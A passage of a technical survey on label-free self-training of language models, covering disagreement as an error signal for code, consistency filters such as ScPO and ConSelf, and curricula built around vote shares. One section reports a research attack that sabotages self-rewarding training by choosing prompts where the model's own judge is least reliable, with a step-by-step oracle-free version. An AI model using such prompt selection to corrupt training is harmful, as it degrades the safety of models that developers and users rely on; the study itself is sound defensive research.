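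Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, put the link between disagreement and error on a firmer footing. They define incoherence as the probability that two programs sampled for the same problem give different outputs on a random test input. Error is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong, so

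P(they differ) ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong)

and incoherence is therefore at most twice the error. If the 8, 3 and 1 programs in the earlier example all gave different outputs from group to group on every input, incoherence would be 0.49, and the error would have to be at least 0.24. In this case vote share gives a tighter bound. At most eight of the 12 programs can be right, so the error is at least 0.33.

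Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python problems, with ten programs and 1,000 test inputs per problem. Among the problems on which a model made some error, its programs disagreed on 69 percent in the first set and 66 percent in the second. The rank correlation between how much the programs disagreed and their error was 0.56 on the first set and 0.69 on the second. When the programs never disagreed, the average error was 19 percent on the first set, compared with 30 percent overall, and 5 percent on the second, compared with 11 percent overall. Disagreement was therefore better evidence of error than agreement was of correctness.

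Adding programs helped more than adding inputs. With GPT-4o on the first set, two programs per problem exposed 40 percent of the problems with errors, ten exposed 72 percent and 50 exposed 81 percent. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased that share only from 68 to 74 percent. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes less likely tokens more common, also increased that share, from 54 to 81 percent.

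Incoherence did much worse when He, Sharma and David tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. They asked how well each signal predicted whether a model's first program was correct, using four models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5. Incoherence had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.69. Their own measure, semantic distance entropy, scored 0.79 to 0.83. It is

SDE = Σ_{i<j} pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

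where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i, and dᵢⱼ is the average difference between groups i and j over the test inputs. Two different normal outputs count as a difference of 1, while some combinations of crashes count as less. On the inputs 8 to 12, the two versions of count_primes differ only at 11, so d is 0.2. Code semantic entropy would treat them exactly like two programs that disagreed on all five inputs. A variant that compares every other group with the first program's group did slightly better than SDE, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84.

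If no program crashes, incoherence is by definition exactly twice SDE, so the two measures would rank problems identically. Yet GPT-4o-mini's AUC was 0.53 with incoherence and 0.83 with SDE. He, Sharma and David credit the advantage of SDE, their measure, to grading differences by size, and describe incoherence as a yes-or-no measure. But incoherence also averages over inputs, so grading alone can't explain the gap. Much of it must come from the treatment of crashes, the choice of test inputs or some other detail of implementation.

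Running programs was less informative in some of their other tests. For the variant anchored to the first program, generating test inputs without any examples from the benchmark lowered GPT-4o-mini's AUC from 0.84 to 0.79. On BigCodeBench, problems often allow several valid outputs, so two programs can disagree and both be right. The AUC there was only 0.67, even after the researchers changed the grouping rule to check whether programs met the same conditions.

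Bouchard and colleagues asked a language model, without running the programs, whether each pair would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. They then grouped the programs by its answers and took the entropy of the groups. On LiveCodeBench this gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 across five models from OpenAI and Google, while text-based semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on four of the five. He, Sharma and David had also tried an entropy based on a language model's judgement of which programs mean the same thing. For GPT-4o-mini it scored 0.61, against 0.86 in Bouchard and colleagues' test. The two teams used different sampling temperatures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the results depend heavily on what the judging model is asked.

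Token probabilities also did better here than in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A score based on the single most uncertain token in a program had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 on the Python problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the five models, this score had an AUC of 0.77, while scores that averaged over the whole program had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.58. Averaging may do worse partly because it hides a doubtful step among many routine ones. But no method did well on Java, where entropy over behaviours had AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.70.

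All the measures that compare candidates require the model to write several of them. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a possible shortcut: training a small classifier to predict whether a problem will have high or low semantic entropy. The classifier can use the model's internal state just before the model starts writing, so screening new problems would take less computation. Producing the classifier's training labels still requires sampling and grouping programs.

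### How much a small sample can settle

Small samples can rank problems fairly well on average. When He, Sharma and David cut the sample from ten programs and ten inputs to three of each, they kept about 93 percent of the original AUC. Choosing a curriculum is harder because it requires a decision on each problem.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how often such decisions change when the model is sampled again. They studied verified training, mainly with a half-billion-parameter model and 1,023 mathematics problems, and labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10 percent of attempts. They then compared two independently produced lists of hard problems by Jaccard similarity, the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

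| Attempts per problem | Expected similarity of the two lists |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| About 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

These figures come from a statistical model. If a problem's true pass rate is p, the number of correct attempts K out of N follows a binomial distribution, and the problem gets the hard label with probability

q = P(K ≤ ⌊0.1N⌋)

With eight attempts, ⌊0.8⌋ is 0, so only problems with no correct attempts get the label. A problem with a true pass rate of 10 percent gets it 43 percent of the time, and one with a pass rate of 20 percent gets it 17 percent of the time. If a problem gets the label with probability q, it appears on both lists with probability q² and on at least one with probability 2q − q². The expected similarity is the sum of q² over all problems divided by the sum of 2q − q².

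Before collecting the data for 40 and 64 attempts, Chakma and colleagues predicted 0.81 and 0.84. They measured 0.85 and 0.87, both within the stated uncertainty. The table's figures for the two largest budgets are extrapolated beyond the 128 attempts used for the fit. All the figures depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so a different model or problem set would need a different number of attempts.

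Most of the instability came from sampling rather than from differences between training runs. With 32 attempts per problem, lists from separately trained models had a similarity of 0.75, but two lists from the same unchanged model had a similarity of only 0.80. Resampling one model reproduced about 81 percent of the disagreement between separately trained models. Labels for problems that seemed unsolvable were also unreliable. Of 218 problems that had never earned a reward during training, the model solved 116 at least once in a later set of 128 attempts.

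How the attempts are grouped also matters. A single estimate from 128 attempts gave lists with a similarity of 0.88. Splitting the same attempts into four batches of 32, and keeping only problems that all four batches labelled hard, lowered the similarity to 0.79.

Chakma and colleagues' numbers don't transfer directly to vote share or entropy, but those signals also vary by chance because they come from random samples. If a model gives its usual answer to a problem 90 percent of the time, 15 independent candidates will all give that answer about 21 percent of the time (0.9¹⁵), and a filter that drops unanimous problems would drop this one just as often. Zhang and colleagues' candidates are probably less informative than 15 independent ones, because each group of five follows the same written observation.

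Unstable labels don't necessarily make training unstable. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the hard-problem filter. One version removed about 5 percent of the usable training signal, and the other removed about 28 percent. The models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on separate test problems, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

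## The case for keeping problems on which the model mostly agrees with itself

This kind of filter drops problems on which the candidate answers are scattered or unanimous, and keeps those on which most agree but a few differ, for two reasons. When most candidates agree, the majority answer is more likely to be right, so the pseudo-label is safer to train on. The few that differ also give training something to contrast with the majority.

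Agreement is evidence of correctness because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions seldom arrive at the same answer several times. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. Two independent solutions are both right with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and they share a wrong answer with probability 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. If they agree, their answer is right 73 percent of the time (0.16/0.22). If three solutions agree, their answer is right 91 percent of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60 percent of the time, an answer shared by two solutions is right only 31 percent of the time.

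In practice, a model's mistakes seem to be spread across different answers often enough for agreement to help. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 candidates per problem from two models on DAPO and found that the majority answer was much less accurate when few candidates supported it. Prasad and colleagues found that the rank correlation between an answer's votes and its correctness was 0.80 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 0.68 on the harder MATH set and 0.92 on ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles). However, these figures cover the least common answer to each problem as well as the most common one. Rare answers are usually wrong, which raises the correlation even if a 90 percent majority is no more likely to be correct than a 60 percent one.

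### Earlier consistency filters

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang et al., 2022) describes an early method of this kind. The method has the model write several step-by-step solutions to each question, uses majority voting to find high-confidence answers, and then trains the model on the solutions that reach those answers, using supervised fine-tuning.

Prasad and colleagues trained the model on preference pairs instead of by imitation. Their method, ScPO, samples eight solutions per problem and drops the problem if the majority answer has fewer than half the votes. It then pairs a solution that gives the most common answer with one that gives the least common, and trains with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in votes. The model also writes new problems, and the same filter removes those the model can't answer consistently.

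They compared both methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with two rounds of training each. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a single answer.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.17 | 14.46 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 56.71 | 16.96 |
| ScPO | 63.91 | 19.72 |
| Preference pairs chosen with true answers | 64.29 | 20.32 |

On both sets, ScPO scored within one percentage point of a model trained with true answers. Both label-free methods filtered by consistency, so the filter alone can't explain ScPO's lead over the older method. ScPO also learned from the answers that lost the vote.

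How much agreement a filter should require depends on the form of the answer. A ZebraLogic answer is a table of names and attributes, and two wrong tables will rarely match in every cell. Prasad and colleagues therefore accepted, in the first round, any puzzle on which two of 16 candidate answers matched. The model's accuracy rose from 11.6 to 17.0 percent after one round and 18.1 percent after two, slightly above the 17.2 percent of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The training puzzles included the test puzzles, without their solutions, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new puzzles.

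### ConSelf, step by step

Zhang and colleagues built a similar filter for code, using the code semantic entropy described above. Their method, ConSelf, works as follows:

1. Sample the usual 15 programs, five for each of three written observations, at a temperature of 1.
2. Run them on the test inputs and calculate the problem's rescaled entropy.
3. Keep the problem only if that entropy is above 0 and below a threshold τ, which is 0.3 for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-Coder.
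4. Give each program a consensus score, and pair the highest-scoring program with up to three lower-scoring ones.
5. Train on the pairs with a version of DPO that gives more weight to winners with higher consensus scores.

The thresholds allow more disagreement than "mostly agrees" might suggest. If entropies in the pool run from 0 to the maximum for 15 programs, a value of 0.3 corresponds to about 2.3 equally common behaviours, and 0.55 to about 4.4. A problem whose twelve surviving programs split evenly into four groups would pass the filter for Qwen2.5-Coder, even though each group has only 25 percent of the vote.

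The consensus score measures agreement one input at a time. For a program c and M test inputs, it is

R(c) = (1/M) Σⱼ (number of programs with the same output as c on input j) / (number of programs with any valid output on input j)

Suppose that of the 15 candidates for count_primes, eight are correct, three never check n itself, one counts 1 as a prime, and three crash. The test inputs are 8, 9, 10 and 11.

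| Version | Programs | Outputs | Consensus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 8 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.85 |
| Never checks n | 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.75 |
| Counts 1 as a prime | 1 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.08 |
| Crashes on every input | 3 | None | 0 |

On each of the first three inputs, 11 of the 12 working programs return 4. On the last, eight return 5. Each correct program's score is the average of these shares, (11/12 + 11/12 + 11/12 + 8/12)/4, or 0.85. One of the correct programs becomes the winner. For the losers, ConSelf gives priority to low-scoring programs that ran without crashing, because their differences from the winner are more informative. It would choose the program that counts 1 as a prime and two of the three that never check n.

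Because each input is scored separately, the winner doesn't always come from the largest group. Suppose that on two inputs, five programs output A then X, four output B then Y, and three output B then Z. The group of five scores 0.42, but the group of four scores 0.46, because seven programs output B on the first input. This seems reasonable for code, where a program that fails only on an edge case can still add support for the right output elsewhere. But the filter and the pairing then use different definitions of agreement.

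### What ConSelf gained

ConSelf's gains were modest, at 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points on average. On LiveCodeBench, they came mostly from the easy problems. Each cell gives the percentage solved before and after training.

| Model | Average, all benchmarks | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.52 → 35.66 | 23.06 → 24.85 | 1.21 → 1.31 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
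| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 61.58 → 63.26 | 44.21 → 48.75 | 9.97 → 10.88 | 0.72 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.56 → 74.39 | 68.58 → 71.33 | 22.05 → 23.26 | 2.97 → 3.33 |

LiveCodeBench has 880 problems in total, so even the largest improvement on its hard problems means at most about three more solved. Zhang and colleagues did not compare ConSelf with a model trained on the expected outputs they had withheld, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement ConSelf achieved.

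The filter greatly reduced the amount of training data. On DeepSeek-Coder, ConSelf trained on 6,372 pairs, about a seventh of the 46,734 used by Self-DPO. The two methods also weight pairs differently, but the filter mattered more in Zhang and colleagues' ablations. Filtering saves computation only during training, because ConSelf still has to write and run programs for every problem to determine which to drop.

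### How strict the filter should be

A stricter filter leaves better pairs but fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues measured this on DeepSeek-Coder by tightening the filter, lowering τ from 1.0 to 0.1, and checking the pairs against the withheld outputs. The share of pairs in which the winner was right and the loser wrong rose from about 15 percent to over 60 percent, while the number of pairs fell. The trained model barely improved on the base model at τ = 1.0, did best at 0.3, and got worse below that.

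At the best setting, τ = 0.3, the filter kept only 6,372 of the 46,734 pairs. By a rough estimate, 15 percent of the original pairs, or about 7,000, were good. Even if 60 percent of the remaining pairs were good, that would be fewer than 4,000. The filter apparently removed nearly half the good pairs, or more, along with around nine tenths of the others. Not all of those others were harmful, since they include pairs in which both programs were right or both were wrong.

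Prasad and colleagues found the same pattern on MATH when they sampled eight solutions and varied the number of votes that ScPO required. The quality column shows how much more often the preferred solution was right than the rejected one, in percentage points.

| Votes required | Pairs | Quality | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.44 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.34 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.36 |
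| 6 | 700 | 68 | 14.76 |

When six votes were required, the model trained on the best pairs but barely improved on its starting accuracy of 14.46 percent. Both teams attribute the decline at strict thresholds to too little data, or data that is too uniform. Another possible explanation is that the model received fewer updates. Prasad and colleagues trained for ten passes in every case, so the smallest set gave less than half as many updates as the set that worked best. Comparing the sets with equal numbers of updates would help separate these explanations.

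Even a strict filter keeps some problems on which the majority is wrong. If 14 of 15 programs share a mistake and the other is right, the rescaled entropy is only about 0.09 under the earlier assumptions about the pool. The problem easily passes the filter, and the correct program is treated as the loser.

Choosing the threshold also takes some outside information. Prasad and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on a held-out part of the training data, and Zhang and colleagues used a separate validation set of programming problems. Both methods require correct answers or outputs. Preparing a small set of checked problems takes much less work than preparing a full answer key, but a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. The best threshold for ConSelf was nearly twice as high for one model as for the other two.

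### The easiest third of a mathematics set

Shafayat and colleagues used a simpler selection method to address the collapse they had seen on DAPO. They kept the one-third of problems with the highest vote shares, about 5,800, and trained on them with SRT for three passes. For comparison, they also trained on the one-third with the highest true pass rates, which can only be selected with the answers.

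Three passes through a third of DAPO is about as much training as one pass through all of it. On the full set, accuracy was falling by about halfway through the first pass. On both easier sets, accuracy kept improving across the three passes and reached about the level of a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. Vote share was therefore a good enough substitute for the true pass rate to delay collapse, at least for this model and this length of training.

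Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on hard problems, training can increase agreement more easily by making the model abandon what it already knows than by teaching it to solve the problems. But the easy sets were also smaller, and the researchers' other experiments suggest that training on small sets is more stable. When they trained on the 30 questions of one AIME contest, the model soon settled on an answer to each question, which left almost no training signal to change it further. Comparing the full DAPO set with its easiest third therefore can't separate the effect of easiness from that of size. A random third would be a better control.

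Unlike ConSelf, this selection requires no minimum level of disagreement, so the top third includes any problems on which the model already gives the same answer every time. These problems contribute no advantage unless the model's answers begin to vary during training.

### Limits on both sides during training

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, apply both limits within reinforcement learning. Their method, EMPO, samples a group of answers to each question and sorts them by meaning. Each answer's reward is the share of the group that has the same meaning, so training on this reward tends to lower semantic entropy. EMPO uses a question only if

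δ_low < H < δ_high

where H is the semantic entropy of the current group of answers. The upper limit excludes questions on which the model is so uncertain that its answers are likely to be unreliable. The lower limit excludes those on which further training would be redundant and could make the model overconfident. It is also meant to preserve some variety in the answers.

ConSelf filters its problems once, before training, whereas EMPO keeps checking the entropy of the model's new answers during training. As training makes the answers more uniform, more questions should fall below the lower entropy limit and be dropped. This could slow a collapse like SRT's, but the effect depends on where the limit is. EMPO samples seven answers to each mathematics question. If six agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.41 nats, the lowest possible without unanimity. If the limit is below that, it removes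 only questions with unanimous answers, which have no effect on the update.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues used EMPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 20,000 questions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 30.7 to 48.1 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for GRPO with true answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of reasoning, EMPO raised a general model of the same size from 32.1 to 50.1 percent, while GRPO with true answers reached 54.5 percent. Both experiments used the reward and the entropy limits together, so they don't show how much the limits contributed.

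Two failures in the same work suggest that self-training needs reliable agreement to start from. Llama 3 base models answered so inconsistently that training did not converge, though instruction-tuned versions did improve. On free-form questions, an early version of the method used a weaker model to decide which answers meant the same thing, and training often increased the reward without improving the answers. Using a model trained specifically to compare answers fixed this.

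### What happens to the hardest problems

The main objection to these filters is that they discard the problems from which the model could learn the most. Only about 600 of the 6,700 MATH training problems passed ScPO's first filter. These made up a third of the training data, and the model wrote the remaining problems itself. The model may be able to solve some of the discarded problems. Yu and colleagues found that samples of 64 candidates contained a correct answer far more often than the majority answer was correct, so they prefer to learn from the whole distribution of answers.

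Zhang and colleagues would answer that a correct candidate is of little use if there is no way to identify it. They accept that ConSelf does little for problems far beyond the model's ability, which still require a stronger teacher model or a test oracle.

Prasad and colleagues reply more optimistically that hard problems can return once the model has improved. In the second round, about 1,200 of the original MATH problems passed the filter, twice as many as before, although the required vote share had risen from 50 to 60 percent. But training on majority answers raises vote shares whether or not those answers are right, so the larger number of passing problems is weak evidence of improvement on its own. Single-answer accuracy rose from 17.36 to 19.72 percent in the second round, while the accuracy of the most common of eight answers fell slightly, from 25.70 to 24.58 percent. This suggests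 that the second round mainly brought single answers closer to the majority answer. A third round added only 0.04 points to single-answer accuracy on MATH. On the hard ZebraLogic puzzles, accuracy rose from 0.4 to 2.5 percent in the first round and stayed there in the second.

The best evidence that a model can progress to much harder problems by itself comes from artificial tasks. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained on their own answers to gradually longer problems and went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit ones. For multiplication and for finding the shortest path through a maze, training without a filter failed because errors accumulated. Majority voting and a filter on answer length removed enough errors for the models to keep improving. The schedule also had to introduce difficulty gradually.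 However, these tasks have a known scale of difficulty, and the same procedure for addition works at any length. Contest problems have neither advantage, and a harder one may need an idea that no easier one contains.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain this kind of progress theoretically. A better model produces more acceptable solutions in each round, which provide more data for the next round, until improvement levels off. They prove that moving from easy to hard tasks gives better guarantees than a fixed mixture under certain conditions on the starting model, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of samples. But their analysis assumes that a verifier accepts only correct solutions. With majority voting, a model can also get more solutions accepted by making the same mistakes more consistently.

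Even training with true answers may mostly increase how often a model produces solutions it could already find. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that their EMPO model and their GRPO model, which was trained with true answers, both beat the starting model when each had a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the starting model caught up and sometimes did better. An answer key would therefore not necessarily have helped the model solve the hardest problems in their setting either. ConSelf selects problems once and doesn't return to the discarded ones after training, so it doesn't show whether they could become useful later.

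## The case for training where the model is most divided

ConSelf's low-entropy filter favours problems that the model can nearly solve already. Other researchers argue that a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time, because almost any sample of its attempts then contains both successes and failures to compare. A model that solves a problem 90 percent of the time has little left to learn from it, while one that succeeds 1 percent of the time rarely produces a correct attempt to learn from.

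### Why even odds give the largest update

With a 0/1 reward and a pass rate of p, a candidate is correct with probability p and then has an advantage of 1 − p. It is wrong with probability 1 − p and then has an advantage of −p. The average squared advantage is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is also the variance of the reward, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 it is 0.09, so by this measure a problem with p = 0.5 gives about 2.8 times as much signal per attempt. The easier problem also wastes more attempts. When p = 0.9, all 16 candidates in a group are correct 19 percent of the time, while at p = 0.5 only about one group in 33,000 is all correct or all wrong.

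*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses an argument from *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) to connect larger advantages to faster learning. For a small update, the expected improvement is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, the vector that sets the update's direction and size. If the model's sensitivity to changes in its parameters is unrelated to the advantage, that squared length is proportional to p(1 − p).

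*Learning-Zone Energy* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) derives a similar expression for the variance of a gradient estimated from a finite sample. But this variance is sampling noise, and the approximation holds only when the average gradient, which is the useful part, is small compared with that noise. So p(1 − p) is better understood as a limit on how much a model can learn from a problem than as a measure of how much it does learn. The useful part may still be largest at p = 1/2, where p(1 − p) peaks. In the simplest model, a single parameter z sets the pass rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope dp/dz is also p(1 − p).

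Both derivations leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would give every group with mixed rewards an average squared advantage of about 1, whatever its pass rate.

### Two tests with an answer key

The argument comes from verified training, where p is the true pass rate. Baroian and Berger's method, Prompt Replay, saves problems that the model solves in 25 to 75 percent of its attempts. Up to three quarters of each later batch comes from these saved problems, starting with those whose pass rates are closest to 50 percent. The model writes new attempts each time, and the method waits at least ten updates before reusing a problem.

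Baroian and Berger tested this approach on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Compared with ordinary training, fewer problems had a pass rate of zero, the average advantage was larger, and accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose faster at first. The Llama model completed about 150 updates in four hours, compared with 50 for ordinary training. But the lead in accuracy disappeared, and in two of the three experiments ordinary training ran for longer and levelled off about two percentage points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that their settings reused problems too aggressively. They ran each experiment once, and they didn't separate the benefit of preferring a 50 percent pass rate from that of avoiding problems with no signal.

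Cui and colleagues score each problem by

E = (1 − p₀) · 4p(1 − p) · (1 + 0.3m)

where p₀ is the pass rate at the start of training, p is the current pass rate, and m is how far p exceeds its recent average. A problem scores well if it was hard at first, has nearly even odds now, and is improving. The model attempts all the active problems but trains only on about 40 percent of them, chosen by score. Average accuracy rose in all eight combinations of model and training set, by 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points over training on everything, with an estimated 36 percent less computation. The largest relative gain, 45.9 percent on the 2025 AIME questions, was a rise from 12.2 to 17.8 percent, or fewer than two of the 30 questions.

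They also compared several ways of choosing problems from MATH. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, using each run's best result.

| Problems used | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 32.6 | 47.5 |
| A random 40 percent | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| All-correct and all-wrong problems removed before training | 35.3 | 46.6 |
| 40 percent chosen by score | 37.9 | 50.0 |

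The random control shows that using fewer problems doesn't explain the gain. In a separate test, removing the 4p(1 − p) term did more harm than removing either of the other two. But Baroian and Berger warn against relying on the Qwen2.5-Math models for this kind of comparison. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on the same 32 problems at every update, and it did at least as well as when they trained it on the full set of 13,000.

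Cui and colleagues' selection step also favors high-scoring problems less than it first appears to. They add random noise to the scores before ranking them and describe the noise as small, but with the distribution they specify, a problem that scores 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely to rank first as one that scores 0. If their code follows the formula, it must select many low-scoring problems.

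Neither team tested its rule with unreliable rewards, which Cui and colleagues leave for future work.

### When vote share replaces the pass rate

Without an answer key, a model can still apply the rule by using the vote share v in place of p. The algebra is the same, because the average squared advantage under a majority-vote reward is v(1 − v). But the rule now tends to favour problems whose pseudo-labels are unreliable.

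If eight of 15 programs for count_primes are correct and the other seven share a bug, the average squared advantage is close to its maximum. But if one of the correct programs had the bug too, the update would reinforce the bug.

A simple model shows how this could change the best choice of problems. Assume that only two answers are possible and that a majority answer with vote share v is right with probability v. The update then helps with probability v and does equal harm with probability 1 − v, so its average useful size is

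(2v − 1) · v(1 − v)

| Vote share | Size of the signal, v(1 − v) | Average useful size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.084 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The useful size peaks at a vote share of about 0.79, and problems with evenly divided votes are no use on average. This supports the case for keeping problems on which the model mostly agrees with itself much better than the case for training where it is most divided.

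Real problems usually have many possible wrong answers, so a majority answer with half the votes can be far ahead of any other answer and more likely than not to be right. This would move the peak back towards 0.5. How far it moves depends on how reliable divided votes are for the model and the problems. On DAPO, Yu and colleagues found that majority answers with little support were much less accurate, so the rule from verified training is unlikely to carry over unchanged.

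### Systems that write their own problems

A model that writes its own problems can aim for a particular level of disagreement instead of searching an existing set for it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The challenger writes problems and the solver attempts them, and the two take turns training. The challenger's reward, which *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) restates in adapting the method to images, is

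1 − 2|v − ½|

where v is the solver's vote share. The reward is 1 when half the solver's answers agree, 0.2 when 90 percent agree, and 0 when they all do. It treats vote shares of 25 and 75 percent alike, although the pseudo-label is usually more trustworthy at 75 percent.

Starting without any problems or answers, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 points on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 3.81 points on general reasoning for Qwen3-8B-Base after three rounds. These results show that a model can improve while training on problems where its answers disagree, but not that 50 percent is the best target. *OpenSIR* (2025), another system that writes its own problems, aims for a solve rate of 70 percent.

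Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use a less precise target. One model plays both roles, starting from a short description of the topic, such as algebra word problems. It writes a problem and then samples four answers to it. Answers that match the majority earn 1, and the problem writer earns

1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 otherwise

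With four answers, the writer receives a reward when two or three of them agree. A 2–2 split therefore gets the full reward, even though the pseudo-label is arbitrary.

For programming, the problem writer also supplies five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes. The writer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. Nobody checks the expected outputs, so the writer's reward can favour faulty tests. If one expected output is wrong, a correct program passes only four of the five tests, and an easy problem counts as suitably difficult.

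Chen and colleagues tested the method on three-digit multiplication, linear equations and 123 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the best results from three runs.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for answer format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | Not applicable |
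| Self-written problems, writer never updated | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Self-written problems, writer updated every five steps | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came without teaching the writer to aim for a particular difficulty. On linear equations, rewarding the correct answer format alone produced 11.3 points of the 16-point gain. Training the writer seems to have mattered more on Codeforces, but updating it every ten steps instead of every five left the score at 32.4 percent, barely above the starting point. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so these comparisons only weakly support the difficulty target.

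The problems became harder as the writer learned. One of the first was 563 + 247 − 189, and by the twentieth step the writer had produced 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. In the solution Chen and colleagues print for this problem, the solver rounds 3.69 down to 3 and answers 235, but the correct answer is about 235.69. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct an error the model makes consistently. They report final test scores but not how the accuracy of the pseudo-labels changed as the problems became harder.

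### Training on the prompts a judge is least sure about

Some self-training methods have the model grade its own answers instead of counting votes, then use the grades to choose which answers go into preference pairs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could sabotage this process just by choosing the prompts. In one attack, they used GPT-5 to find the prompts on which the model's grades were least accurate, then concentrated training on them.

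They also built a version that needs no outside grader, which they call oracle-free re-ranking:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model.
2. For each answer, read the probability q that the model's own judge assigns to a positive verdict.
3. Average 4q(1 − q) over the answers.
4. Rank the prompts by this average and train on those at the top.

The formula matches the central term in Cui and colleagues' score, except that q is the judge's belief about an answer instead of a measured pass rate. Cui and colleagues use the term to find the most useful problems, while Zhu and colleagues use it to find prompts with weak training signals.

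On safety questions, three rounds of training with ordinary prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality, as graded by GPT-5, from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. Training with the GPT-5 version's re-ranked prompts lowered it to 74.5 percent. Across four models and two self-training methods, the oracle-free version never did more damage than the GPT-5 version at the same stage of training, but the difference may be small. When Zhu and colleagues built attacks on one model and used them to train another, the GPT-5 versions were only slightly more harmful than the oracle-free ones.

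With the GPT-5 version, answer quality fell by 2.5 points in the first round and by another 12.9 over the next two. The later decline disappeared when the original model continued to do the grading. A poor choice of prompts is therefore more dangerous when the model learning from them also grades the next round.

This is indirect evidence about training on divided votes, because a judge can be uncertain about 15 identical answers or confident about each of 15 different ones. But the experiment shows that uncertainty in a self-assigned reward can indicate a bad training signal as well as an opportunity to learn.

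### Rewarding measured progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, object to any reward for the problem writer based on agreement or estimated difficulty, because the writer can learn to score well with problems that are badly posed, repetitive or impossible to learn from. *OpenSIR* ran into repetition and needed a separate reward for variety. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* adds that a solver's confusion doesn't show whether a problem would teach it the intended skill, in this case tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a different proxy, disagreement among several solvers, to steer the writer towards harder questions.

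Sundaram and colleagues' method, SOAR, rewards the writer for how much its problems improve the solver. They call the two models the teacher and the student, and both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At each step, the teacher writes sets of 64 problems with answers. A student trains on one set for ten updates and then attempts a sample of 64 hard problems that the teacher never sees. The reward for the set is

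accuracy after training − accuracy before training

The student then returns to its earlier state so that the next set can be compared fairly. If the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, the student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point.

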